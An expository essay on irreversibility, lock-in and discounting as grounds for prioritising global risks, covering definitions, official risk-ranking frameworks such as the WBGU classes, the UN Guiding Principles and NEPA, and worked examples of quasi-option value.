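# Irreversibility and Lock-in as Reasons to Act Now on Global Risks, and the Problem of Valuing Lasting Damage

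## Irreversibility, lock-in and discounting: the basic concepts

A harm is irreversible when nobody can undo it, or can do so only at a prohibitive cost, within the period that matters to the decision. Governments, economists and philosophers often treat irreversibility as a reason to deal with some risks before others. The Rio Declaration of 1992 names "serious or irreversible damage" as grounds for acting before the science is complete, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). Yet people use the word loosely. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) examined 91 scientific articles in which irreversibility or reversibility played a substantial part, and found that about three quarters of them defined neither term.

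Suppose three harms are equally likely and each costs society $10 million a year. A chemical spill pollutes a river, which recovers in 20 years. A civil war leaves a region unstable for about 60 years. A species dies out. A ranking based only on yearly cost and probability would rank the three equally.

The three harms differ in duration. The river costs $200 million in all and the unstable region $600 million, while the loss from the species' extinction keeps growing for as long as there are people to miss it. An analyst could count duration as part of the size of the harm, since it only adds more years to the sum. But the order in which we act also depends on what can still be done after a delay. If a government turns to the river ten years late, it has lost ten years of clean water but can still clean up the river. Peace talks that start ten years late may still shorten the instability.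 A conservation programme that starts after the last breeding pair has died cannot save the species. A government with money for one project this year therefore has some reason to begin with the species.

That reason favours acting before the loss becomes final, which need not mean today. If the species would survive another thirty years without help, it could be sensible to deal with the river first. Waiting can also have advantages, since people may learn something in the meantime. Quasi-option value is economists' term for the extra value of preserving something now in order to decide later with better information. The chapter *Quasi-option value* in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis begins from the intuition that a decision calls for more caution when it destroys an asset for good than when the asset could be recreated.

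### Three definitions and their time horizons

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the strictest definition of irreversibility in 1974. In their example, a public authority must choose between keeping a virgin redwood forest for recreation and opening it to clear-cut logging. The logging is irreversible in the sense that reversing it would be infinitely costly, so the authority could not restore the forest whatever it later learned about the forest's value.

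Cleared forests can grow back, however. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, describe how a succession of other plant and animal communities occupies the land after loggers clear a mature forest. The original community returns only after a very long time, in many cases centuries, if it returns at all. The cost of reversal is infinite for a planner who looks fifty years ahead, because no amount of money can produce a 300-year-old tree by then, but it may be finite for one who looks a thousand years ahead, provided the animals of the old forest have survived somewhere else.

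Claude Henry, who worked on the same problem in the same year, called a decision irreversible if it greatly reduces the variety of future choices for a long time. This test is looser because the old state need not be gone forever, and the cost of restoring it need not be infinite. A war that drives out a region's doctors, judges and engineers could qualify, since a generation might pass before the people there could again choose to run their own hospitals and courts. Henry's definition does not specify how long "a long time" is.

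Ecologists have a measure of reversibility that depends on the time horizon, which is the probability that a disturbed system returns to its old state within a given time. Irreversibility then becomes a matter of degree. If a lake has a constant chance p of recovering in any one year, its chance of having recovered within T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. With p at 2%, that chance is 18% after ten years and 87% after a hundred. The damage is therefore close to irreversible for a mayor planning over two terms, but probably reversible for someone planning for great-grandchildren. An extinct species has zero probability of returning over any horizon, unless technology changes the odds. Buhr and colleagues note that developers of "de-extinction" techniques claim to be able to overcome extinction.

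The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has changed its definition of irreversibility. Buhr and colleagues quote both versions. In the panel's fifth assessment, a changed state is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. In the sixth, recovery must take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". If a spill poisons a river in a day and the river takes 20 years to clear, the damage is irreversible under the older definition, read literally, although the panel added that it had centuries and millennia in mind. Under the newer definition, the damage is reversible for anyone planning a century ahead.

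Whether a change counts as irreversible depends on the time scale, and scientists and officials choose different ones. Two influential studies in the review of climate tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which a system's own feedbacks carry it to a different state, distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. An ice sheet that took 3,000 years to regrow would be irreversibly lost on the political horizon but recoverable over 10,000 years. A claim of irreversibility therefore needs to name the period before it can inform a decision.

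### Persistence, hysteresis, path dependence and lock-in

Persistence is how long a harm lasts if nobody repairs it. Landmines stay dangerous for decades after a war, but clearance teams can remove them, so the harm is both persistent and reversible. The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes the same distinction. It counts a change as more reversible if the effects would fade once people stopped fuelling them, and also if people could reverse the effects by trying. Both IPCC definitions cover only recovery through natural processes, so strictly speaking they describe persistence. A policymaker who reads "irreversible" in a climate report still has to ask whether anyone could repair the damage and at what cost.

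A system shows hysteresis if it does not return to its old state when the pressure that changed it returns to its old level. The Greenland ice sheet is an example. According to Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023), part of an international scientific assessment, the lost ice would come back far more slowly than it is now disappearing, and only if the global temperature fell below its pre-industrial level. Hysteresis thus makes reversal harder without always ruling it out. Some researchers call a change irreversible if recovery requires reducing the pressure below its old level, as the climate scientist Tim Lenton did in a 2014 definition that Buhr and colleagues reproduce. Others reserve the word for changes that no reduction in the pressure can reverse.

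Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events, including accidental ones, through effects that reinforce themselves. Suppose a government hands out farmland by lottery. The winners can pay for their children's schooling, and the children find better jobs and use their wages to buy more land. The grandchildren's incomes still reflect the result of the lottery. A land tax or free schools might still close the gap, so the inequality is path-dependent but still reversible.

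Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, in which one outcome has become very hard to leave or the range of likely outcomes has sharply narrowed. *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice* (Doorn, 2025) discusses the Northern European Enclosure Dam, a proposal that would create lock-in on a huge scale. Two barriers, one between France and England and the other between Scotland and Norway, would turn the North Sea into a lake and protect more than 25 million people from the rising ocean. Once the sea outside stood well above the towns behind the barriers, opening them would flood those towns.

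Building the dam would not necessarily be a mistake. Its proponents estimate that doing nothing would cost five to ten times as much as protection or managed retreat, though Doorn observes that their calculation omits the effects on marine life and local livelihoods. She also warns that some path dependencies are more objectionable than others. Lock-in makes an outcome hard to leave, and whether that is bad depends on the outcome and on how likely later generations are to want something else.

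Writers on the very long-term future use "lock-in" somewhat differently. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on lock-in through artificial intelligence, applies the term to any feature of the world that becomes stable for centuries or longer. This is closer to persistence, since it would include a custom that lasts a thousand years because each generation likes it, even if any generation could drop it. The essay concedes that its definition is vague and suggests the philosopher William MacAskill's phrase "persistent path dependence" as more precise. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) addresses the opposite worry, that the effects of present actions "wash out" over long enough periods.

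History explains part of the confusion. In *Irreversibility in Economics*, Perrings and Brock (2009) trace the economic analysis of irreversibility to three literatures that developed independently. The first covers investments with irreversible consequences and the future opportunities they forgo, as in the redwood problem. The second covers the dynamics of systems with several equilibria, or states in which the system could settle, and includes hysteresis. The third grew out of complex systems theory and covers entrainment, which economists call lock-in or lock-out.

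The division matters in practice because modellers in one literature usually assume what researchers in another investigate. The authority can use an investment model to work out how much to sacrifice to keep the redwoods standing, but the modeller has assumed that logging is irreversible. Whether a cleared forest recovers depends on ecological dynamics. If people keep logging long after learning that the forest was worth more alive, the reason may be the sawmills, roads and jobs that have grown up around the timber.

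### The objection that every act is irreversible

Time runs in one direction, so in a sense every loss is final. Sunstein gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. Likewise, if a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody can have that oil in that time. If every option is irreversible in this sense, irreversibility cannot be a reason to prefer one of them.

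Sunstein argues that whether an act is irreversible depends on how we describe it. Any act is irreversible by definition if we describe it narrowly enough, such as building this highway on this land in May, but under a broader description the highway is reversible because a later government can tear it up. Environmentalists who worry about irreversibility have the broader kind of description in mind. They mean a large-scale change in conditions that is permanent or nearly so. To justify precaution, Sunstein thinks the change must also be for the worse and big enough to matter, since nobody proposes a precautionary policy against permanent but minor losses such as that of a wisdom tooth.

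This answers the tennis player example, but it leaves the concept of irreversibility with almost nothing to add. If permanence only makes a harm more serious, a proper measure of the harm already includes it. Sunstein sees this problem and looks for a more distinctive role for irreversibility in the value of staying flexible while information is missing, and in the loss of things, such as species, that people do not value on the same scale as money. He kept both ideas in a later article, *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010), which extends the discussion to medicine and public health.

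Fisher and Krutilla had offered a seemingly more direct answer. They grant that nobody can change a past decision, and ask whether anyone can repair its consequences. A manufacturer who produces too much this month can produce less next month, with negligible loss. One who builds too large a factory suffers for longer, though the effect on the economy as a whole is very small.

Their best example is the geysers of Yellowstone National Park. If the country preserves the geysers for visitors, it gives up some electricity, but a later legislature can repeal the protection and drill. If it drills first, the underground pressure falls, the geysers eventually stop, and no known technique restarts them. Both choices use up time that can't be recovered, but only drilling removes the other option. This kind of asymmetry is enough for the concept of irreversibility to guide a decision.

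The philosopher Kai Spiekermann also rejects the charge of emptiness. In *Irreversible loss* (Spiekermann, 2022), he holds that a sensible conception of irreversibility avoids it, and that some irreversible losses are worth trying to prevent. In an earlier lecture, *Irreversible Losses* (Spiekermann, 2019), he compared the destruction of the Great Barrier Reef with the filling-in of a local pond. The pond may be gone just as permanently, yet people care far more about the reef. He infers that an account of irreversible loss needs a substantial theory of what will be valuable to future generations. The comparison is also a reason not to rank risks by permanence alone.

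### Present value and the discount rate

To compare the river with the species in money, an analyst must add up costs that fall in different years. Economists do this by converting each future cost into a present value, its worth today:

PV = D / (1 + r)^t

D is the damage, t is the number of years until it occurs, and r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the weight given to future costs and benefits falls. At a rate of 3%, damage of $1 million in 100 years has a present value of about $52,000. An analyst who accepts that rate would spend up to $52,000 today to prevent the damage. People have long disagreed about how to set the rate, and much of the disagreement is about the Ramsey rule, a formula for calculating it from assumptions about ethics and economic growth.

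The present-value formula has no term for reversibility. A loss of $1 million in year 100 has the same present value whether people can repair it in year 101 or never. Permanence affects the result only by adding losses in year 101, year 102 and so on, and any positive discount rate gives each later year less weight. Discounting therefore works like a gradual time horizon. An analyst may agree that a species is gone for ever and still choose a rate that gives almost no weight to most of the time it will be missing.

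## How official risk rankings use reversibility

A present-value calculation has no separate entry for permanence, but many official frameworks list reversibility alongside the size and probability of a harm, usually without a price or a discount rate. Some frameworks give irreversible harms top priority or ban them, while others only require officials to record what will be lost.

### The German Advisory Council's six classes of risk

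*World in Transition* is the 1998 report of the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a scientific body that advises the German government. The council wanted to sort global environmental risks into classes, attach a strategy to each class, and set priorities on that basis. Ortwin Renn, a sociologist on the council, and Andreas Klinke, an associate researcher, did most of the work on the classes. They explain the scheme in English in *Prometheus Unbound* (Klinke and Renn 1999).

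The council's case for precaution starts from the limits of trial and error. In its report, which Germany's federal government reprinted in full for parliament (Bundesregierung, 2000), the council gives the example of deforestation in ancient Greece. Erosion still limits how the soil there can be used, but the damage stayed local. If the Gulf Stream failed, the whole world would have to live with the consequences. The council therefore wants more precaution when the consequences reach further and there are fewer ways to compensate for them.

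Klinke and Renn judge each risk by eight criteria. Extent of damage and probability of occurrence are the usual two, and they add six more:

- Incertitude is the uncertainty that remains after experts have estimated the probabilities.
- Ubiquity is how widely the damage spreads, which they link to justice within a generation.
- Persistency is how long the damage lasts, which they link to justice between generations.
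- Reversibility is whether anyone can restore the earlier state, for example by replanting a forest or cleaning water.
- Delay effect is the time between the cause and the damage.
- Potential of mobilisation is the conflict and protest a risk provokes, especially when people think the risks and benefits unfairly shared.

In a 2002 version of the scheme, published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, the pair separated unfairness from protest and made "violation of equity" a ninth criterion.

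Persistency, rather than irreversibility, is linked to future generations. This makes sense for a dump that leaks for 200 years, because it burdens people who never agreed to it, even if engineers could dig it up at any time.

The criteria place each risk in one of three areas. A household landfill belongs in the normal area, where uncertainty is low and people can largely reverse the damage. For these risks, the council considers it enough to multiply probability by damage and rely on existing law. A risk enters the intermediate area if it clearly exceeds the limit on even one of the aggravating criteria, such as irreversibility or persistency. Dams and hazardous-waste landfills are examples. The intolerable area is for risks that also bring little benefit, or whose probability multiplied by damage is extreme, such as nuclear winter. The usual response to these is a ban or a moratorium.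 The council aims to bring risks down into the normal area, where routine management is enough, rather than to zero.

This test uses a threshold rather than adding up scores. A risk whose damage cannot be repaired falls outside the normal area even if it scores well on all the other criteria, and a second extreme score does not automatically move it further out.

Risks outside the normal area then go into six classes, which the council named after figures in Greek myth.

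| Class | Probability | Damage | Special feature | Example | First strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damocles | Low | High | None | Nuclear power plants | Reduce the potential for disaster |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | None | Earthquakes | Find out the probability |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | None | Mad cow disease (BSE) | Take precautions |
| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain | High persistency | Persistent organic pollutants | Develop substitutes |
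| Cassandra | High | High | Long delay | Gradual climate change | Strengthen long-term responsibility |
| Medusa | Low | Low | High mobilisation | Electromagnetic fields | Build public confidence |

Klinke and Renn describe risks in the Pandora class as widespread, persistent and irreversible, and add that compensation for such damage will scarcely be possible. Of these three traits, however, their overview of the classes lists only "high persistency". They define duration and reversibility separately, but nearly merge them in the class where they matter most.

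For Pandora risks, the top priority is to find substitutes, through research funding and subsidies for alternative ways of producing the same goods. Reduction and containment come next. Regulators can limit where and when companies release a substance, set exposure standards, cut quantities with tradable certificates, impose strict liability or ban the substance. Emergency management comes last. This order suits a pollutant such as the pesticide DDT, because emergency crews cannot recover it once it has spread through the world's food chains.

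Klinke and Renn follow an invented chemical through the scheme. Companies in many countries use it, it breaks down very slowly, and scientists have reasonable grounds to suspect irreversible effects, so it starts in the Pandora class. If research confirms the suspicion, regulators should ban or replace it. But if much time has passed between exposure and harm, a ban may come too late to achieve much, and the chemical moves towards the Cassandra class. If regulators can stop it from spreading worldwide, they limit the harm and give scientists time to measure the damage. The chemical moves to the Pythia class during that research, and from there it may eventually reach the normal area.

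The three harms used as test cases here fit the scheme unevenly. The Pandora class includes long-lasting changes to living systems, yet the scheme puts the loss of biological diversity under Cassandra, because the damage comes late and people ignore it. Its first recommendations for extinction, the plainest case of irreversible harm, are therefore greater awareness and long-term commitments. That is defensible, since nobody can manufacture a substitute for a species, but it means that irreversibility alone does not determine a risk's class. War enters only through nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and faulty nuclear early-warning systems. The 1999 version covers inequity through perceived unfairness and the conflict it causes, so an injustice that its victims have learned to endure quietly could score low.

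### Remedy and delay in the UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set a standard of conduct for all companies. Under them, a company should judge the severity of a harm by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people it affects, and irremediable character is the limits on restoring victims to their earlier situation or an equivalent one.

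Suppose a factory owner owes overtime pay to 2,000 workers and keeps the fire exit locked in a workshop where 50 people work. The owner can pay the wages later with interest, but nobody can compensate a worker who dies in a fire. Unlocking the exit therefore comes first, even though it affects far fewer people.

"Irremediable" is not quite the same as "irreversible", because remedy, in the United Nations text, includes apologies, rehabilitation and compensation as well as restoring what was lost. A worker who loses a finger is irreversibly injured, but money, surgery and retraining may repair much of the damage to the worker's life. The definition for companies therefore depends on what can still be done for the victims, whereas the German council's definition concerns only the physical state of the world.

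Under Principle 24, companies should address all the harms they are involved in, but if they cannot do so at once, they should begin with those that are most severe "or where delayed response would make them irremediable". Severity already takes into account whether a harm can be remedied, but the clause about delay adds harms that can be remedied now and not later. Suppose a solvent damages workers' nerves, and doctors can reverse the damage only in the first three months. The harm may not rank as especially severe while it is still remediable, but the company should still address it early because it will be irremediable after three months.

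According to the official commentary, severity is relative to the other harms the company has found. A company with ten minor problems therefore still has a most severe one, and it cannot use the test to decide how much to spend. Severity also leaves out probability, which a company needs to compare a possible fire with wages it is certainly withholding.

The principles were written for harm to people. In a draft guide, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2023) notes that the principles' due diligence process does not explicitly mention the environment, but says companies should now apply it to environmental harm too.

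Legislators have adopted the test in different forms. Under the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, since narrowed to far fewer companies, irreversibility is one of the things that make a harm severe. Germany's Supply Chain Act of 2021 lists the severity of a violation, its reversibility and its probability as separate items. A compliance officer who scores each item on the German list but uses the UN's definition of "severity" will count reversibility twice, because that definition already includes it.

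### Environmental law, climate assessment and AI rules

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is about acting before the science is complete, not about ranking risks. It applies only to cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage". The declaration is not binding, but the climate convention of the same year contains almost the same phrase. Taken literally, the "or" means that damage would qualify if it were irreversible but trivial, or serious but easy to repair. Principle 15 leaves open how much a government should pay for precaution when it faces several such threats with one budget. Sunstein tries to fill that gap with his precautionary principle for irreversible harm.

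Under the EU's directive on environmental impact assessment, national authorities decide whether certain projects, such as a holiday village or a wind farm, need a full assessment. They must consider the "expected onset, duration, frequency and reversibility" of the impact, along with its size, extent and probability. The 2014 amendments added another factor, whether the impact can be effectively reduced, which few other frameworks include. The directive sets no weights or thresholds for these factors, so an official can note that the loss of a peat bog is irreversible and still conclude that the project needs no full assessment.

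The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses a list of criteria to identify "key risks", and it has changed how the list treats irreversibility. In the fourth assessment (2007), "persistence and reversibility" was a separate criterion from magnitude. In the sixth (2022), irreversibility became one aspect of magnitude, and persistence became part of the timing of the risk. The change makes it harder to count permanence twice, but also harder to see how much permanence contributes to a risk's high rank. Like the other two lists, the panel's has no fixed weights and relies on expert judgement.

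US law has the oldest of these provisions. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency that plans a major action with significant environmental effects must describe any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of resources. The US Forest Service distinguishes the two words. Extinction and the removal of ore are irreversible. If a ski resort occupies a hillside for thirty years, the timber that would have grown there is irretrievable, but the decision is reversible because foresters can replant afterwards. This distinction addresses the objection that every act is irreversible because time has passed.

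Congress amended the clause in 2023, and it now covers commitments of "Federal resources". Read literally, the new wording excludes much of what a private company might destroy on its own land under a federal permit. In 2025 the White House withdrew the government-wide regulations under the act, so each agency now relies more on its own procedures.

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, when the European Commission considers adding a use of AI to the high-risk list, it must assess how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. An outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible, so a grave power cut that engineers repair in two days might fall outside that part of the definition. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose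 AI lists difficulty of reversal, along with speed and cascading effects, among the features that contribute to making a risk "systemic".

### Evidence that the criterion changed decisions

The German council's scheme left little trace of this kind. Klinke and Renn report that the council classified 21 global risks and that the responsible ministries received the results. In April 2000 the German government welcomed the analysis and praised the scheme for considering the kind of damage, particularly its reversibility, as well as uncertainty. It promised to examine the individual suggestions and adopt suitable ones. In the 2001 Stockholm Convention, governments agreed to restrict persistent organic pollutants worldwide, much as the Pandora strategy recommends. This is weak evidence of the scheme's influence because negotiations began in 1998, the year of the report.

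European chemicals law gives a clearer case. Under the REACH regulation, the EU can require special permission for a substance because it is very persistent and builds up strongly in living things, even without proof that it is toxic. The EU listed musk xylene, a synthetic fragrance, on this ground, and from August 2014 companies needed permission to sell or use it. The legal test was persistence rather than irreversibility, so regulators had to show how slowly the substance breaks down, which a laboratory can measure, but not that nobody could ever clean it up.

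In the United States, irreversibility has mainly affected the timing of decisions. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a federal appeals court considered oil and gas leases on about 1.3 million acres of national forest in Montana. The court allowed agencies to sell leases without a full environmental study if the government could later forbid any disturbance of the surface. Other leases gave up that power. The court treated their sale as an irretrievable commitment, so it required the study first, even though both kinds of lease covered similar forest and might have led to similar wells.

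The National Environmental Policy Act, however, regulates only procedure. An agency may cause an irreversible loss once it has properly described that loss, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on how thorough a study must be. The Endangered Species Act goes further. While an agency consults wildlife officials about a project, it may not make any irreversible commitment that would rule out reasonable alternatives.

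There is less evidence about companies. The severity test has clearly shaped legislation, but it is hard to tell whether it changed the order in which managers dealt with problems, because companies rarely publish which harms they decided to leave until later. In the cases that can be traced, reversibility seems to make the most difference when it has a definite legal consequence, such as a sales ban or a study that must be done first. There is much less sign of an effect when it is one item on a long list.

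### A scoring example and the problem of double counting

Many organisations turn such lists into numbers. For example, an official might score three harms from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst.

| Harm | Damage | Irreversibility | Duration | Sum of damage and irreversibility | Sum of all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ecosystem loss | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Regional war | 5 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
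| Entrenched inequity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

When the risks are scored only on damage and irreversibility, ecosystem loss and war tie, and inequity comes last. Adding duration to the score moves both ecosystem loss and inequity above war.

The extra column adds little information because the duration scores nearly repeat the irreversibility scores. If the ecosystem loss lasts a long time because nobody can undo it, the official has counted the same fact twice, for ten points. Permanence now makes up two thirds of the total. If the official doubles the weight of damage to compensate, the totals become 14 for the ecosystem, 14 for the war and 13 for inequity, which is the original order, so the new ranking was a result of the weights. Klinke and Renn saw that some of their criteria are "tightly coupled", and their threshold test is less vulnerable to double counting because it doesn't add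 scores together.

In other cases, dropping one of the two columns would lose information. A persistent harm, such as an unequal distribution of land, may still be reversible. If a fire destroys the only stock of a vaccine during an epidemic, nobody can replace it in time, but the loss may no longer matter by the following year.

There is also no correct set of weights for the official to use. Klinke and Renn accept that choosing the criteria and making trade-offs between them both involve value judgements, and they want experts, affected groups and citizens to make these judgements together. Deliberation makes the weights more legitimate, but a different group of citizens could reasonably choose others.

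The scale causes trouble too. Adding scores assumes that a step from 1 to 2 means as much as a step from 4 to 5, and that a point of damage is worth a point of duration. There is one reading under which a sum makes sense. Let damage mean harm per year, and let each extra point, on both scales, stand for ten times as much. A harm with damage score d and duration score t then causes 10^d units of harm a year for 10^t years:

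total harm = 10^d × 10^t = 10^(d + t)

Adding the two scores now amounts to multiplying yearly harm by the number of years. The ecosystem gets 2 + 5, the war 5 + 2 and inequity 3 + 4. Each total is 7, so the harms are equally large before any discounting. Irreversibility is not part of this sum. As with the river and the species, it affects what happens if help comes late.

None of the three columns measures what action can achieve. The climate panel and the EU's impact-assessment directive both have a criterion for this, but the panel considers a risk more "key" if people have little ability to respond to it. That makes sense for a warning, but a government deciding where to spend money would often want the opposite, since spending does little good against a harm that nobody can reduce.

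Suppose each of the three harms amounts to 100 units, and the official can fund one programme now and the other two in five years. Conservation would prevent 4 units of harm if started now and none if started later, because the ecosystem will be gone by then. Peace mediation would prevent 20 units if started now and 12 if started later, and land reform would prevent 10 or 9. Delay would therefore allow 4 more units of harm to the ecosystem, 8 more from the war and 1 more from inequity. The official should begin with mediation, even though only the ecosystem would be lost for good.

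Now suppose that mediation in five years would still prevent 18 units. Delaying mediation would then lose only 2 units, so conservation should come first. The damage to the ecosystem is equally irreversible in both cases, but in the second the official can do more about the war after waiting. Of the frameworks above, Principle 24 and the Endangered Species Act's rule on irreversible commitments come closest to addressing how much can still be done after a delay.

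## Decision models: what it is worth to keep an option open

The official who compared conservation, mediation and land reform knew how much each programme would still achieve in five years. Real officials usually have to guess, though they may know more by the time they decide. Economists have a model for valuing the prospect of learning more when one of the choices is permanent.

### The Arrow–Fisher–Henry model

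*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) began from the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated matters of chance as certain. Henry reached much the same result as Arrow and Fisher. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) restated the model in simpler notation.

A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of wild land. Development is permanent. In the first period, the planner knows what development would yield in that period, but not what the land will be worth afterwards. Researchers may find out before the second period, for example by discovering a useful drug in one of the plants, but the planner can choose again only if the land is still wild. Fisher and Hanemann assume that benefits change in proportion to the area developed, so the planner can do no better than to develop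 all of the land or none of it.

Suppose the land is a wetland and there is no discounting. Developing it now yields $65 million in total, while developing it later yields $60 million because some years of income are lost. If the planner preserves it for good, it turns out to be worth either $100 million or nothing, with equal probability.

A planner who expects to learn nothing has to rely on the average value of preservation, which is 50. Developing later is worth more than that, at 60, so waiting is worth 60. Developing now is worth 65, so the planner develops now.

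A planner who will learn the wetland's value can preserve it if it is worth 100 and develop it if it is worth 0. Waiting is then worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80

and beats developing now by 15. The quasi-option value is 80 − 60 = 20, the amount by which the prospect of learning raises the value of waiting.

The average of 50 is misleading because it commits the planner to preservation even after research has shown the wetland to be worthless. In fact the planner would then develop it, so the bad outcome is 60 rather than 0. Using the average therefore undervalues waiting. It does no such harm to the value of developing now, since that leaves no later choice to improve. This is why replacing uncertain values by their averages favours the irreversible option. In general,

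quasi-option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop]) ≥ 0

where E is the average over all possible outcomes. Choosing the best option in each case cannot give a lower average than choosing one option for every case. The result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Someone who is indifferent between a sure 50 and a coin toss for 100 would also wait.

Analysts have long made this error. Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that using expected values may seem irrational, but that this has not stopped "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author".

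How much the planner should give up to wait for news depends on how likely the news is to arrive and how reliable it is. If it arrives with probability p, waiting is worth 60 + 20p, which exceeds 65 when p is above 0.25. Now suppose the news comes from a survey that identifies the wetland's true value 75% of the time. After a good report, preservation is worth 75 on average, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 60 = 67.5, which is still slightly more than 65. If the survey were right only 60% of the time, even a good report would make preservation worth no more than development, so the survey would add nothing to the value of waiting.

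Waiting can be the better choice even when development is reversible, if reversing it costs enough. Suppose engineers could return a developed wetland to its full value of 100 for a fee. The planner could develop now and restore the wetland if it proved valuable. With a fee of 4, this plan would be worth 0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 65 = 80.5, slightly more than waiting. With any fee above 5, waiting is better.

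Fisher and Hanemann applied the method to a partly real case. In the 1970s, a deliberate search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, found a perennial wild relative of corn that might help breeders produce perennial corn. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would bring such a benefit, and a much higher chance that development would pay. The expected future benefits were $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development, and the option value was $0.328 billion. A planner should therefore develop at once only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. A planner who ignored the chance to learn more would develop for any positive difference. Most of the inputs are assumptions, so the result is weak evidence of the actual habitat's option value. But the example shows that an option value of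 hundreds of millions of dollars can be only about a tenth of the expected future benefits of development.

In this model, keeping the option open means leaving the land alone. With many global risks, however, the option disappears unless someone pays to keep it. If the wetland were drying out and needed pumps to survive until the research was finished, the planner should be willing to pay up to 15 for them, since waiting is worth 80 and developing now is worth 65. Some philosophers extend this reasoning to human survival, because extinction would end all later choices.

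### Quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck option value

Economists who study business investment have their own concept of option value, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized in a 1994 book. A company that can build a factory now or later holds something like a financial option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that this value generally differs from quasi-option value. The paper extends Mensink and Requate's 2005 correction of Fisher's argument that the two are formally equivalent.

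Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the planner waits. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the extra value of being able to wait and learn, compared with a choice between now and never. Traeger also defines a simple option value, which is the value of being able to develop later even if nobody learns anything. Applied to the wetland, his formulas give:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
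| --- | --- | --- |
| Net present value of developing now rather than never | 65 − 50 | 15 |
| Simple option value | 60 − 50 | 10 |
| Quasi-option value | 80 − 60 | 20 |
| Dixit–Pindyck option value | 80 − 65 | 15 |

The usual cost-benefit rule is to go ahead if the net present value is positive, which would mean developing the wetland. Under Traeger's corrected rule, the planner should develop now only if the net present value exceeds the sum of quasi-option value and simple option value. Here the net present value is 15 and the sum is 30, so the planner should wait. The Dixit–Pindyck value gives the same answer more quickly, because a positive value is enough to justify waiting.

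The difference matters when someone reports an option value without saying which one it is. Suppose developing the wetland now yielded 85 instead of 65. The quasi-option value would still be 20, because it depends only on what happens if the planner waits. The net present value of developing now would be 35, which is more than the 30 from waiting, so the planner should develop at once and the Dixit–Pindyck value would be zero. A positive quasi-option value therefore counts against developing now, but other benefits can outweigh it.

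Fisher argues for equivalence by subtracting the value of the best plan without learning from the value of the best plan with learning, and cancelling the terms they share. This works if the planner would wait in both cases. In the wetland example, the planner would wait with learning but develop without it, so the difference is 80 − 65 = 15 rather than 20.

That 15 is also the most the planner should pay for the research. Fisher and Hanemann suggest estimating quasi-option value by asking decision makers what they would pay for information, assuming they hadn't yet developed the land. Someone who had already promised to wait would pay up to 20, but someone still free to develop would pay only 15, because without the research they would develop and get the 65.

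### When the prospect of learning favours less precaution

The wetland example favours precaution because information about the wetland is useless once the wetland is gone. But decisions are often a matter of degree, such as how much to emit or how many fish to catch, and people can partly make up for an early mistake later. When the prospect of learning more leads to a more flexible first choice, economists call this the irreversibility effect. In 1980 Larry Epstein published a condition for predicting whether the prospect of learning makes the first choice more or less flexible.

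Epstein's condition concerns how the benefit of doing slightly more now, such as developing one more acre, depends on what people will later believe. Better information makes later beliefs more extreme in both directions without changing their average. The planner should develop less now if more extreme beliefs lower the average benefit of the extra acre, and more if they raise it. If they can do either, the condition does not determine whether to develop more or less.

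In the wetland example, developing now is better than waiting by 5 if the planner's belief stays at even odds. If research reveals whether the wetland is valuable, developing now is better by 5 when it proves worthless and worse by 35 when it proves valuable. The average is −15, so the prospect of learning is a reason to preserve the wetland.

The opposite can happen with pollution. Suppose extra emissions today bring a gain of 25 but will later cause damage of either 100 or 0, with equal probability. The country can prevent the damage by offsetting the emissions with deeper cuts later, at a cost of 40. A planner who expects to learn nothing before then would make those cuts, because 40 is less than the average damage of 50. But 40 is more than the gain of 25, so this planner avoids the extra emissions. A planner who will know the damage in time makes the cuts only if they are needed, at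 an average cost of 20, and should therefore emit more now.

News about the wetland is worth 20 to the planner if the wetland is still there, and news about pollution is worth 20 if the planner has emitted. Otherwise the news is worth nothing. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, the irreversibility effect holds if the value of information rises with flexibility. In the pollution example, information is worth more after the less cautious choice, which is to emit.

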